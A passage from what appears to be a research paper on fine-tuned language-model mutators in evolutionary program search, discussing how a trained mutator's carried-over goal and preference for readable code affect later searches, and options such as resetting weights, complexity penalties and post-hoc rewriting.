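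The carried-over goal can help when the tasks are similar. Wang and colleagues trained a model on circle packing, then used it on other mathematical problems without further training. On average it did better than the untrained model, and it often did as well as models trained on those problems. All the tasks required similar numerical optimization code, so the model may have learned a general skill. Nobody has run the harder test of training a mutator on one evaluator and then using it with another that rewards the opposite.

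A separate model that Lehman and colleagues trained to design robots for particular terrains, such as a tunnel or bumpy ground, shows what strong specialization can look like. It tended to produce a single design for each terrain, which worked well there and failed on the others. The researchers had chosen the terrains because no single design would work on all of them. The model received the terrain as an input, so it could switch between designs, but a mutator specialized to one evaluator would have no such input.

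The obvious precaution is to reset the model. Yuksekgonul and colleagues train only a small set of added weights, which a user can discard to recover the original model. EvoTune also starts each training phase from the original weights, but it trains on programs from the whole run, so resetting alone does not remove the run's goal. Resetting also restores the model's original preferences, and the user has to pay for training again. If the software resets and retrains the model automatically whenever the evaluator changes, the user still replaces only one file, but retargeting takes longer and costs more than with a fixed model.

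### Whether to keep the preference

Some users may want to keep the preference, because people can check and maintain readable programs. Kravatskiy and colleagues argue that dividing the code into three functions makes it easier to interpret and debug, and their expert's successful edits support this. Reading a program can also reveal problems that the evaluator does not measure. The organizers of the graphics competition noticed that TTT-Discover's program stored some values at low precision, which the rules allowed but which might make larger calculations unstable.

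Readability matters less when the program's output can be checked separately. For the overlap problem, anyone can verify the final list of numbers without understanding the program that found it. But the owner of a program that will run for years in a company's data center might reasonably accept a slightly lower score for clearer code.

The reply is that a wish for simpler programs belongs in the evaluator, where the user can see it and decide how much it should count. A user could subtract a penalty for complexity, as in the parsimony pressure of classical genetic programming. The penalty fixes how many points of score a given reduction in complexity is worth. If the user relies on the mutator instead, that number depends on the selection strength. The user also can't apply the mutator's preference to one project and drop it for the next. Even with an explicit penalty, however, the user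 would still have to cancel the mutator's own preference to make that penalty the only one.

Readability is hard to measure well. The best bin-packing program that Surina and colleagues print has a long description and names such as "innovation factor". Its "time influence" is the sine of a constant times the bin's position in the list, which has nothing to do with time. A measure that rewarded comments and descriptive names would give this program a high score, although it is very difficult to understand. Program length is easier to measure but can favor dense code. If a language model judges readability instead, its preferences affect the search again through the evaluator, though the user can set their weight.

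Another option is to ignore readability during the search and have a model rewrite the winning program afterward. When Peitek and colleagues repeatedly asked a model to make ordinary code more readable, it rarely broke the programs. The user can rerun the evaluator to confirm that the score hasn't changed. Rewriting can fix poor names and tangled structure, but it has to preserve the program's behavior, so an unfamiliar method will remain unfamiliar.
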